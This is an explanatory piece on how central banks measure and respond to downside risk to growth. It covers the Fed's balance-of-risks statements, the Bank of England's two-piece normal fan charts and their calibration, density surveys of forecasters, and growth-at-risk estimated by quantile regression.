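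Further evidence comes from *Risk Management-Driven Policy Rate Gap* (Caggiano, Castelnuovo and Nodari, 2018), which added financial uncertainty to a Taylor rule for 1969–2008, using the data policymakers had at the time. It found that the interest rate responded systematically to uncertainty only under Greenspan and his successor, Ben Bernanke, when uncertainty lowered the rate by as much as 0.75 percentage points.

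Cieslak and colleagues used transcripts of the rate-setting committee's meetings from 1987 to 2019 to measure what worried its members before they discussed policy. After allowing for the staff's forecasts, they found that greater pessimism about the economy made members more inclined to lower rates, and greater uncertainty about inflation made them more inclined to raise rates. The second finding suggests that managing risk can favor higher rates, although critics sometimes treat it as an excuse for low ones.

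Attempts to infer preferences from decisions still depend heavily on the model. In *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) assume that the Fed tries to maximise one quantile of its possible future welfare instead of the average. They ask which quantile would explain the interest rates it set between 1954 and 2025. They conclude that the Fed mostly favoured low rates but had some hawkish periods, and that it may have been less concerned about downside risks than simple rules imply.

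### Downside risk in the committee's statements

From 1983 to 1999 the Federal Open Market Committee recorded its leanings in its instructions to the New York Fed's trading desk. The instructions could be symmetric or tilt towards higher or lower rates. The committee never officially explained what a tilt meant, but investors cared about it. Cieslak and colleagues cite research that found the substance of the instructions reached the *Wall Street Journal* within a week of the meeting 11 times between 1989 and 1993.

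In February 2000 the committee began to publish its view of the balance of risks to the economy instead. It saw higher inflation as the main risk until December, when it judged that economic weakness had become the main risk. Two weeks later it cut its interest rate by half a point.

The committee changed its language again in August 2007. According to Adrian and colleagues, New York Fed president Timothy Geithner warned at the 7 August meeting that the turmoil in financial markets could cause substantial damage, and that colleagues who waited for clear evidence of weaker demand would act too late. In its statement that day, the committee acknowledged somewhat greater downside risks to growth but still named inflation as its main concern. Ten days later it announced that those risks had "increased appreciably", although recent data still showed the economy expanding at a moderate pace.

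The Federal Reserve did not hold to that view consistently. After cutting rates in September and October 2007, it described the upside risks to inflation and the downside risks to growth as roughly balanced. In January 2008 it cut its rate by three quarters of a point between scheduled meetings, citing a weaker outlook and increasing downside risks to growth.

The balance of risks has been an explicit consideration in the Fed's strategy statement since 2012, as Bauer and colleagues note. In September 2025 the Fed's policy committee judged that downside risks to employment had risen, and gave the shift in the balance of risks as a reason for cutting its rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

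People use the phrase in different senses. Bauer and colleagues use it for the direction in which outcomes are likelier. In remarks collected by the research firm Wrightson, a Fed official describes it as a judgement about both skewness and the economic costs that go with it. An outsider who reads that risks lie to the downside therefore can't tell whether the committee thinks a slump has become more likely or is more worried about the damage one would do.

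### The case against insurance

The most basic objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes or even list them all. Adrian and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" for doubt about both the right model of the economy and the shocks that will hit it. Greenspan conceded much of this. He thought policymakers could quantify only a few risks with any confidence, and usually only by assuming that the future would resemble the past.

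A policymaker can choose the policy that does best in the worst case, which requires no probabilities. Garga and colleagues warn that the results can be sensitive to which worst case the policymaker has in mind. Some central banks prefer to describe scenarios without saying how likely they are.

A policymaker may not need an exact probability, however. If a rate cut costs 1 unit when no crisis comes and saves 20 units when one does, it is worth making if the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. In December 2007, according to Adrian and colleagues, the New York Fed's staff put the probability of negative growth at roughly 15 per cent. If negative growth was the event to insure against, the cut would have been worth making even if the true probability were half that. If the cut saved only 5 units, the threshold would be 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. The staff's estimate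 would then fall just short, and a slightly higher one would reverse the decision, so a rough density that is good enough in the first case would be nearly useless here. A policymaker who rejects the cut without giving a probability is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

Keeping interest rates lower as insurance against a recession also has drawbacks when no recession comes. Garga and colleagues simulated a policymaker who initially thinks a recession likely and learns only gradually that none is coming. Rates start out lower than they would have been without the fear of recession, and later have to rise above that path to compensate. Money and Banking notes that lower rates can also reduce the risk of a slump in the near term but encourage borrowing that raises the risk later. A central bank that considers only the effect on next year's inflation when deciding how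 much insurance to take out may therefore set rates too low.

Greenspan replied that policymakers should weigh the drawbacks of insuring against a risk each time, and that the balance does not always favour lower rates. In 1979, with inflation threatening to get out of control, the Fed judged that a sharp tightening would do less harm than letting prices accelerate. Insuring against a risk that never materialises is not necessarily a mistake, but policymakers cannot tell from one quiet year whether the insurance was sensible, unnecessary or the reason the year was quiet.

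Greenspan's critics also thought his approach relied too much on judgement and was too hard to explain, and some wanted the Fed to follow a formal rule. He answered that simple rules could not account for changes in how the economy worked and were best used as an aid. Kilian and Manganelli's work narrows the gap between rules and judgement, because their rule is a formula that responds to risks. But it requires a central bank to estimate a density and specify its loss function, which an ordinary Taylor rule does not.

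A committee may be unable to agree on those losses. If two members both accept forecast B, one who minds shortfalls and overshoots equally would plan on growth of 2.3 per cent, while one who thinks shortfalls are nine times as bad as overshoots would plan on 0.1 per cent. Garga and colleagues acknowledge that it is challenging for a committee to agree on a single loss function or a single set of probabilities.

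Adrian and colleagues argue that a density forecast separates how likely each outcome is from how bad it would be, since it describes the risks and leaves each committee member to weigh them. Members may still disagree, but the density can show which of the two they disagree about. A point forecast helps them less, because much of their disagreement is about risks. Cieslak and colleagues examined committee members' objections to the policy of the time and found that the need to counter risks was a much more common reason than the economic forecast alone.

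## How do fan charts and surveys attach probabilities to a forecast?

For a long time, the probabilities in density forecasts came mainly from human judgement. A central bank can ask its policy committee to agree on one set of probabilities, or it can survey many outside forecasters and average their probabilities. The best-known example of the committee method is the Bank of England's fan chart, which first appeared in February 1996.

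Before then, the Bank published a central path for inflation inside a shaded area. The area extended above and below the path by the average past forecast error, so inflation would normally have stayed inside it just over half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley write in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers often took the edges for upper and lower limits, and that small changes in the central path got too much attention. The Bank's own officials spent at least as much time discussing how the path might be wrong as adjusting it.

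### How the committee set the fan

The fan chart replaced the shaded area with bands of red that fade towards the edges. The new Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, took responsibility for the chart in 1997, and that November the Bank added a green one for GDP growth. For each chart the committee had to choose a mode, a width and a skew.

The committee chose the assumptions about the economy that it thought most likely, and the staff used a model to help turn them into a path for the mode. For the width, the staff started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the committee decided whether the future looked more or less uncertain than that period. In February 2003, for example, the committee temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq.

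To set the skew, the staff reran the model with a different assumption whenever the committee thought a risk was lopsided, and the committee gave that alternative a probability. In 1997, for example, members of several building societies received windfall gains when the societies became banks. The Bank assumed that members would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to spend above that amount than below it. The staff multiplied the effect of each such risk by its probability and added up the results to get the gap between the mean and the mode.

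Suppose the committee thinks growth of 2 per cent is most likely, but sees a 20 per cent chance of a credit squeeze that would take 2 points off growth. That risk puts the mean 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points below the mode, at 1.6 per cent. The staff then look for a curve with a mode of 2 per cent, a mean of 1.6 per cent and the chosen width.

### The two-piece normal distribution

The Bank's curve joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, after scaling both so that they meet at the mode. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to the German scholar Gustav Fechner, whose book on the subject appeared in 1897, ten years after his death. If the mode is μ, the spread below it σ₁ and the spread above it σ₂, the density is

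f(x) = A exp[−(x − μ)²/2σ₁²] for x ≤ μ

f(x) = A exp[−(x − μ)²/2σ₂²] for x ≥ μ

The constant A = 2/[√(2π)(σ₁ + σ₂)] makes the total probability equal to one. Three results follow:

Probability below the mode = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)

Mean = μ + √(2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁)

Variance = (1 − 2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁)² + σ₁σ₂

In the credit squeeze example, spreads of 1.5 below the mode and 1.0 above it produce the required gap. The chance that growth falls below the mode is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. The mean is 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 per cent, and the standard deviation is 1.26 percentage points.

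Zero growth lies 2/1.5 = 1.33 spreads below the mode. An ordinary normal curve has 9.1 per cent of its probability below that point. The scaling multiplies this by 2σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) = 1.2, so the chance of a contraction is 11 per cent. The table compares the skewed curve with a symmetric one that has the same mode and standard deviation.

| | Symmetric | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.7 |
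| Mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Chance of contraction | 6% | 11% |
| 5 per cent quantile | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 95 per cent quantile | 4.1 | 3.5 |

To draw the darkest band, the staff start at the mode and move outwards in both directions, keeping the curve equally high at the two edges, until the band contains 10 per cent of the probability. They then add pairs of lighter bands, each pair containing another 10 per cent, until the fan covers 90 per cent.

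In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.8 to 2.1 per cent and the whole fan from −0.5 to 3.6. The median and the mean both lie below the darkest band. Growth has a 6 per cent chance of falling below the fan and a 4 per cent chance of rising above it, so the lower edge is close to growth-at-risk but not equal to it. The chart is blank below that edge, so it leaves out the outcomes that someone worried about a slump would most like to see. *Censored Density Forecasts* disputes the common assumption in tests of the fan charts that the Bank has described the full density.

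A two-piece normal also has tails only slightly heavier than those of a normal curve, even when the skew is extreme. This matters for a forecast like B in the first section, which has a one-in-ten chance of a bad year. A two-piece normal with B's mode, mean and standard deviation gives a 9 per cent chance of contraction, close to the true 10 per cent, but its 5 per cent quantile is −0.5, while B's is −1.6. Britton and colleagues thought the Bank could switch to a curve with two humps if two distinct scenarios were almost equally likely, a condition that a one-in-ten chance of a bad year would not have met.

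### What the central path leaves out

If a committee becomes more worried about a slump but does not change its view of the most likely outcome, the centre of the fan does not move. In the table, moving from the symmetric to the skewed curve almost doubles the chance of a contraction but leaves the published central forecast at 2 per cent. Readers can see the change in the chart only by comparing the widths of the bands on either side of the centre.

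In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) objected that the mode is the right point forecast only under an "all-or-nothing" loss, where a tiny error is as bad as a huge one. He proposed drawing the bands with equal probability in each tail, which would shift them towards the side with the greater risk. He also objected that the mode understated average inflation over several years, which the definition of monetary stability referred to, when the risks were on the upside.

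The gap between the mode and the mean can be large enough to affect a decision. In the Bank's forecast of November 2022, with the interest rate held at 3 per cent, the most likely rate of inflation at the end of 2025 was 0.84 per cent and the mean was 1.34 per cent, according to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*. Both were below the 2 per cent target, but the shortfall was almost twice as large when measured by the mode.

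Other institutions choose a different centre. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which judges whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets, explains in *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* that it aims for a forecast equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median. With the skewed curve above, the OBR would publish 1.7 per cent and the Bank 2.0, even if they agreed about every risk.

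### Were the fans the right width?

A density forecast is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fell inside the bands. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) did this for 22 of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, starting with the committee's first in August 1997. The central half of the density should have contained 11 outcomes, but it contained 15.

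The average error of the mean forecasts was almost zero, so the problem was the width of the forecast distributions. The skew mattered little in those years. The committee saw upside risks in 13 of the forecasts and downside risks in four, but the mean exceeded the mode by only 0.075 percentage points on average.

NIESR, which also began to publish inflation probabilities in February 1996, overstated uncertainty even more. For most of its forecasts, it had used errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher and less stable. Wallis thought both institutions had looked too far back.

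Bank staff reached a similar result with slightly more data. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, counted how many outcomes fell within the central 50 per cent bands:

| Forecast | Outcomes | Inside the 50 per cent band |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 25 | 13 (52%) |
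| GDP growth, two years ahead | 21 | 15 (71%) |

These samples are smaller than they look, because forecasts made a quarter apart cover mostly the same period.

The growth fans had the opposite fault at short horizons. In forecasts for the quarter already under way, 12 outcomes lay above the 98th percentile, where there should have been at most one. Elder and colleagues found that the main cause was revisions to the GDP figures, and the Bank widened the growth fans at short horizons in August 2005. *The GDP fan charts*, which evaluated the fans using two estimates of GDP, also found problems at shorter horizons.

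The Bank had almost halved the width of its inflation fan since 1998, but its staff did not think it should have narrowed it faster. They could see that the economy had become calmer but couldn't confidently explain why, so they could not tell whether the calm would last. They also pointed out that it may be right to include a risk in the forecast even if it never materialises. Later events support their caution. The August 2021 forecast for inflation at the end of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. A symmetric 90 per cent band just wide enough to include that error would need a standard deviation of 5 points, about eight times the typical one-year error of 2015–19.

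*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the fan charts over a longer period, ending in early 2025, using three versions of a test that covers all horizons at once. The inflation fans passed all three versions, while the growth fans failed two. But over twenty years, bands that are too wide in calm periods can offset bands that are too narrow in turbulent ones, so a pass on average is weak evidence that the fans will be reliable in the next crisis.

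Forecasters can instead use market prices to set the fan's width and skew. *Quantifying Uncertainties in Global Growth Forecasts* (Ohnsorge, Stocker and Some, 2016) did this for the World Bank, using a two-piece normal distribution for world growth. Its inputs were the prices of options on American shares and on oil, together with private forecasts of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The fan can widen as soon as option prices imply more uncertainty, but only in proportion to weights estimated from past data. For example, if uncertainty about share prices accounts for 20 per cent of the variance of past growth errors and its own variance doubles, the variance of the growth forecast rises by 20 per cent and its standard deviation by about 10 per cent.

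The Bank of England no longer features its fan charts prominently. It still publishes them in its databank, but according to Adrian and colleagues it now bases them only on past forecast errors, without the committee's judgement.

### Surveys of professional forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters is the oldest continuous source of density forecasts for the American economy. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. Every quarter, respondents give point forecasts and divide 100 per cent probability among set ranges of growth and inflation. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the average probability for each range. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 respondents and used 11 ranges for growth.

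The ECB has run a similar survey since its foundation, with questions about growth, inflation and unemployment. The Bank of England has asked outside forecasters for inflation probabilities since 1996 and for growth probabilities since 1998.

The ranges a survey offers forecasters limit what it can show. Boero, Smith and Wallis report in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction* that the Bank of England cut the number of growth ranges in its survey from six to four in May 2003. The lowest range changed from "below 0" to "below 1 per cent", so the survey could no longer give the probability of a contraction. Merging the top ranges also made forecasters look more certain under some methods of calculating the variance, although their views had probably changed little.

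### Disagreement and uncertainty

The average density is usually wider than the densities that went into it. Suppose that forecaster i expects growth of mᵢ with variance σᵢ², and that the average of the n expectations is m. For each forecaster, the expected value of growth squared is σᵢ² + mᵢ². Averaging these values and subtracting m² gives the variance of the average density:

σ² = (1/n) Σσᵢ² + (1/n) Σ(mᵢ − m)²

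The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual forecasters, and the second is the disagreement between them. If one forecaster expects growth of 1 per cent and another expects 3, each with a variance of 1, the average uncertainty is 1 and the disagreement is also 1, so the average density has a variance of 2.

Many surveys collect only point forecasts, so economists often use disagreement between forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty, which can be badly misleading. Two forecasters who both expect 2 per cent, each with a variance of 4, are very unsure but do not disagree. Two others who expect 1 and 3 per cent, each with a variance of 0.25, disagree a good deal, yet their average density has a variance of only 1.25. Judged by point forecasts alone, the second pair would wrongly seem more uncertain than the first. The mistake is most dangerous when forecasters agree on a central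 path because none of them can tell whether or when a crisis will come.

Boero and colleagues prefer to measure uncertainty by the square root of the first term alone, which leaves out disagreement. That is a sensible measure of how unsure a typical forecaster is, but a policymaker who doesn't know which forecaster to believe has reason to include both terms.

The same choice arises when a survey publishes quantiles. The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School ask American macroeconomists for theirs, and Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) plots the average 10th and 90th percentiles around the median forecast. Averaging quantiles leaves out most of the disagreement between forecasters. If the two forecasters in the example, who expect 1 and 3 per cent with a variance of 1, both have normal densities, the average of their 10th percentiles is 0.7 per cent, while the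 10th percentile of their average density is 0.15 per cent. The chance of a contraction is 8 per cent under the average density, but only about 2 per cent under a normal curve built from the averaged quantiles.

### How far can the survey probabilities be trusted?

Some forecasters are far too sure of themselves. Boero and colleagues examined over 5,000 individual densities from the Bank of England's survey between 1996 and 2005. Respondents often gave the outer ranges no probability, and some put all of their probability in just two ranges. From May 1999 the inner ranges for inflation were half a percentage point wide, so anyone who used only two of those was certain that inflation would stay within a one-point band.

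Such certainty could be reasonable for the current quarter, because the Bank's own forecast errors at that horizon had a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points in Wallis's sample. A year ahead, the standard deviation was 0.42 points. If those errors were normally distributed, the outcome would have fallen outside even a perfectly centred 1-point band almost one time in four.

In *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, Wallis, Boero and Smith found that forecasters in the same survey also differ widely in how much uncertainty they report. Better information might justify some of the difference. Averaging the densities helps with the rest, because disagreement widens the combined density and can make up for individual densities that are too narrow, but it cannot help when all the forecasters are overconfident about the same number.

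Rounding is hard to tell apart from overconfidence, because a forecaster may report a zero probability for an outer range they consider impossible or just unlikely. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10 per cent reports a 4 per cent chance of contraction as zero and a 6 per cent chance as 10 per cent. Rounding matters little in the middle of the distribution, but growth-at-risk concerns the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and rounding can remove that whole tail.

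Point forecasts and densities from the same person do not always match. Boero and colleagues cite research on the American survey for 1992–2004 that compared point forecasts with the mean, median and mode of each respondent's density. Where they differed, the point forecast was more often the optimistic one, with higher growth and lower inflation. A habit of reporting the most likely outcome cannot fully explain this, because the comparison included the mode. The difference is a good reason to collect both point forecasts and densities.

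Survey densities can also be slow to reflect new risks. In December 2007, respondents to the American survey put the probability of falling output at less than half the New York Fed staff's estimate.

Recent surveys show that forecasters do revise their probabilities, mostly for the near future. In the second quarter of 2026 they put the chance of a contraction in that quarter at 17.9 per cent, down from 20.9, but raised their estimates for the following three quarters, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). Three months later they reversed course:

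| Quarter | Chance of contraction, second-quarter survey | Third-quarter survey | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2026 | 25.1% | 13.3% | −11.8 |
| Fourth of 2026 | 24.5% | 20.0% | −4.5 |
| First of 2027 | 25.7% | 21.5% | −4.2 |
| Second of 2027 | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |

For the third quarter of 2026, the median growth forecast rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent, while the estimated chance of a contraction almost halved. The point forecast alone would have made the improvement look minor. For the second quarter of 2027, the estimated chance of a contraction hardly changed. Two surveys are too few to be sure, but forecasters seem to default to a probability of a little over 20 per cent when they look most of a year ahead. If so, the survey provides little information about how downside risk at that distance changes over time.

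Forecasters were still fairly calm about the outlook at the end of the year. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports forecasts of continued growth and a low probability of contraction. In the FT-Booth survey published in December, respondents most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and they saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause.

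Central banks also survey their own economists. In March 2017 the New York Fed began to include averaged probabilities from about 13 members of its research group in its confidential briefings. In the ECB's internal survey, the Quantitative Risk Assessment, staff name the main events that could push the economy away from the baseline. According to Adrian and colleagues, the survey also records whether each risk is to the upside or the downside, and what it implies for the width and skew of the forecast. This resembles the Bank of England's old procedure, except that the ECB collects the judgements by survey and uses them as part of its internal assessment of risks.

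## How does quantile regression measure downside risk to growth?

The probabilities in fan charts and surveys come mostly from judgement. Quantile regression, which the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates them from data. It measures how a chosen quantile of growth, such as the 5 per cent quantile, has moved with indicators such as the state of credit markets.

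The method relies on a penalty for wrong predictions that economists now call the pinball loss. If τ is the level of the quantile, written as a fraction, then predicting q when the outcome is y costs

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 10 per cent quantile, τ is 0.1. The penalty is 0.9 for a prediction that is one point too high but only 0.1 for one that is one point too low, which favours low predictions.

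Suppose growth in five past years was −4, 0, 1, 2 and 3 per cent. A forecaster who predicts −4 every year is too low by 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, or 22 in total, which gives a penalty of 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. A forecaster who predicts 0 every year is 4 points too high in the worst year, which gives a penalty of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and too low by a total of 6 points in the best three years, which adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The total penalty is 4.2, so −4 is the better prediction. The table repeats this calculation for other predictions and quantiles.

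| Prediction | 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 19.8 |
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

The prediction with the smallest penalty is −4 at the 10 per cent level, 0 at 25 per cent, 1 at 50 per cent and 3 at 90 per cent. At 50 per cent, errors of the same size in either direction carry the same penalty, so the best prediction is the median. Predicting the mean of the five outcomes, 0.4, would give a penalty of 4.8.

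This works for the same reason that the finance ministry in an earlier example should plan on a low quantile. When a share τ of the outcomes lies below the prediction, the gain from raising it slightly equals the loss.

But five years are too few to say much about the tail. The best prediction is −4 at every level below 20 per cent, so the estimates of the 10 per cent and 1 per cent quantiles are the same. If growth in the worst year had been −8, the 10 per cent quantile would also have been −8, but the median would still have been 1.

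### Adding predictors

Suppose those five years all followed tight credit, and five other years followed easy credit and had growth of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 per cent. This table shows each group's mean and the quantiles found by minimising the pinball loss within the group.

| | After easy credit | After tight credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent quantile | 1.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
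| Mean | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 90 per cent quantile | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

An ordinary least squares regression, which minimises squared errors, would estimate only the difference in means, −1.6. Quantile regression estimates the other three differences, which show that when credit was tight, bad years were much worse but good years were just as good.

Credit conditions vary by degrees, so in practice economists fit a line for each quantile. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of the Fed's policy discussions, sets out the standard equation:

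Quantile τ of future growth = α + β × current growth + γ × NFCI

The NFCI is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which is positive when credit is tighter than average. A computer finds the values of α, β and γ that minimise the total pinball loss over all past quarters. It does this separately for each τ, so the slopes can differ between quantiles. About 5 per cent of past outcomes fall below the 5 per cent line.

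*Density Forecasting*, a set of training slides by IMF staff (Lafarguette and Wang, 2020), warns against confusing quantile regression with a threshold model, in which credit conditions affect growth more once they are tight enough. Each quantile's fitted line is straight, so a rise in the NFCI from 0 to 1 lowers the 5 per cent quantile by exactly as much as a rise from 3 to 4.

### The estimates in *Vulnerable Growth*

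Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone applied this method to the United States in *Vulnerable Growth* (*American Economic Review*, 2019). Their data run from 1973, when their NFCI series begins, to the end of 2015. This weekly index combines 105 measures from money, bond and share markets and from banks and other lenders, and they averaged it over each quarter. They predicted growth over the next quarter and over the next four quarters, both at annual rates.

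The slope on the NFCI was steeply negative at the low quantiles and much flatter at the high ones. When credit tightened, the median of future growth fell and the distribution spread out. Both changes lowered the low quantiles, but they roughly cancelled in the upper tail, so the 95 per cent quantile hardly moved. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone add in their 2018 post on *Liberty Street Economics* that growth and the NFCI are largely uncorrelated in normal times, and that quarters with extremely tight credit account for most of the negative slope in an ordinary regression.

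To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone simulated 1,000 histories from a linear model with normally distributed shocks, in which the true slope is the same at every quantile. At both ends of the distribution, the slopes estimated from the real data differed from the ordinary regression slope by more than this model would usually produce. The differences were significant at the 10 per cent level, a fairly lenient standard.

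The slope on current growth was about the same at every quantile. Weak current growth therefore lowers the 5 per cent quantile by about as much as it lowers the median, and it doesn't predict the distance between them. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone conclude that current growth helps to predict the median but is uninformative about the tails. That wording is too strong, because the tails shift with the median.

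They also tried replacing the NFCI with share price volatility, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, or the gap between the yields of lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. The quantiles responded less to these than to the full index, although high volatility did predict lower growth at very low quantiles. The corporate bond gap contributed surprisingly little at any quantile, so the result seems to depend on combining many measures.

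Lin and Song (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions*, repeated the regression with data up to 2025. In an ordinary regression, a one-unit rise in the NFCI lowered average growth by 1.3 percentage points over the next quarter and by 0.6 points over the next year. They tested whether the slope could be zero at every quantile, and whether it could equal the ordinary regression slope at every quantile. The table shows the p-values from their main test. A low p-value means the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were true.

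| Hypothesis about the NFCI slope | Quantiles | Next quarter | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is zero | 10 to 90 per cent | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| It equals the average effect | 10 to 90 per cent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| It equals the average effect | 5 to 30 per cent | 0.29 | 0.006 |

The clearest result, in the bottom right corner, is that over a year the effect of tight credit on the lower tail differs from its effect on average growth, even when the data stop before the pandemic. Over one quarter, Lin and Song found no significant difference. Their test also treats the average effect as known exactly, which makes differences look somewhat more certain than they are. The asymmetry in *Vulnerable Growth* is therefore well supported for the year ahead, but less so for the next quarter.

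### From four quantiles to a density

A handful of quantiles does not give the probability of a contraction or the average of the worst outcomes. To get those, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone fitted a smooth curve to the estimated 5, 25, 75 and 95 per cent quantiles in every quarter. They used the skewed t-distribution of Adelchi Azzalini and Antonella Capitanio, whose density is

f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√[(ν + 1)/(ν + z²)]; ν + 1), where z = (y − μ)/σ

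Here t is the density of Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose tails can be fatter than a normal curve's. T is the probability of falling below a given value under such a curve. The α in this formula is unrelated to the α in the regression.

The location μ moves the whole curve left or right, and the scale σ stretches it. The shape α sets how lopsided it is. With α = 0 the curve is symmetric, and with a negative α the factor T is larger on the left, which lengthens the lower tail. The tails are fat when the degrees of freedom, ν, are small, and they approach those of a normal curve as ν grows. With four parameters and four quantiles, the curve can usually pass through all four points.

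This invented example uses α = −1 and a very large ν to keep the arithmetic simple. When credit tightens, the location falls by one point and the scale rises by one.

| | Easy credit | Tight credit |
|---|---|---|
| Location μ | 3 | 2 |
| Scale σ | 2 | 3 |
| 5 per cent quantile (growth-at-risk) | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| 25 per cent quantile | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Median | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 75 per cent quantile | 3.0 | 2.0 |
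| 95 per cent quantile | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| Chance of contraction | 13% | 44% |

Growth-at-risk falls by 3 points while the 95 per cent quantile falls by only 0.2, although the shape of the curve has not changed. The location of a lopsided curve is not its centre. Under easy credit, for example, the location is 3, the same as the 75 per cent quantile.

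Growth-at-risk is the 5 per cent quantile of the fitted curve. The expected shortfall is the average of the quantiles from 0 to 5 per cent. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone call its counterpart in the upper tail the expected longrise.

They also use a less familiar measure, downside entropy, which compares the fitted density f with an unconditional density g that ignores current conditions:

Downside entropy = ∫ f(y) × [log f(y) − log g(y)] dy, taken over all y below the median of f

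Downside entropy is large when current conditions make low growth much more likely than usual. Suppose that f, the distribution of growth given current conditions, has a median of 1 per cent, with a 25 per cent chance of a contraction and a 25 per cent chance of growth between 0 and 1 per cent. Suppose also that in g, the unconditional distribution, the chances of these outcomes are 10 and 15 per cent. Calculated from these two ranges alone, downside entropy is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.10) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.15) = 0.36.

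Downside entropy can be low even when expected shortfall is severe. This happens if growth always has a long lower tail, because then no quarter is unusual. Downside entropy also rises when the whole distribution shifts down without changing shape, so it doesn't measure tail risk alone. In the US data, the two measures moved closely together, and both varied much more than the equivalent measures for the upper tail.

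### The densities of 2006, 2008 and 2014

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone compare the fitted densities for three quarters with densities that use current growth as the only predictor. Credit was easy in the second quarter of 2006, when the Fed was finishing a long series of rate rises, and adding the NFCI made the density narrower and more positively skewed. Adding it had the same effect in the last quarter of 2014.

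In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, adding the NFCI had the opposite effect. It lowered the density's mean, increased its variance and made its skewness more negative, with most of the difference in the lower tail. A forecaster who looked only at current growth would have seen a weak economy but greatly underestimated the chance of a very deep recession.

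The density for 2006 was not wrong, although it looks too optimistic in hindsight. It covered growth only up to the middle of 2007, and the recession began that December. The example also shows that the measure reflects current credit conditions, which are often easiest while borrowers and banks are taking on the debts that later cause trouble.

Over the whole period, the fitted scale followed the NFCI most closely, while the shape and the degrees of freedom were fairly stable and had little connection with either predictor. Most of the movement in the lower tail therefore came from a falling location and a rising scale, as in the invented example. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone obtained similar lower and upper quantiles from a simpler model with a normal distribution, in which the predictors shift the mean and the variance. A third method, which does not assume linear relationships, also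 gave a volatile lower tail and a stable upper one, although its lower tail moved more smoothly, so the finding about the lower tail does not depend on the skewed t-distribution. Economists still dispute whether the skewness changes over time.

A rise of one standard deviation in predicted volatility also went with a fall of 0.8 standard deviations in the mean predicted a quarter later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both predictions come from the same two predictors. If the NFCI lowers the predicted mean and raises the predicted volatility, the two will be negatively correlated however growth turns out.

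### Why would the lower tail move more?

One explanation is that the financial sector amplifies bad shocks. When borrowers default or asset prices fall, banks lose capital. Banks that are close to their borrowing limits then have to lend less and sell assets, which lowers prices and causes further losses. Companies that cannot borrow cut investment. Good shocks don't set off an equally strong boom, because banks that are far from their limits can already lend as much as they want. A small shock may therefore do much more damage when banks are weak than when they are strong.

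The other explanation is that financial prices are a signal. Investors may notice trouble before it appears in the GDP figures and demand higher interest rates from risky borrowers. Tight credit would then precede bad outcomes without causing them.

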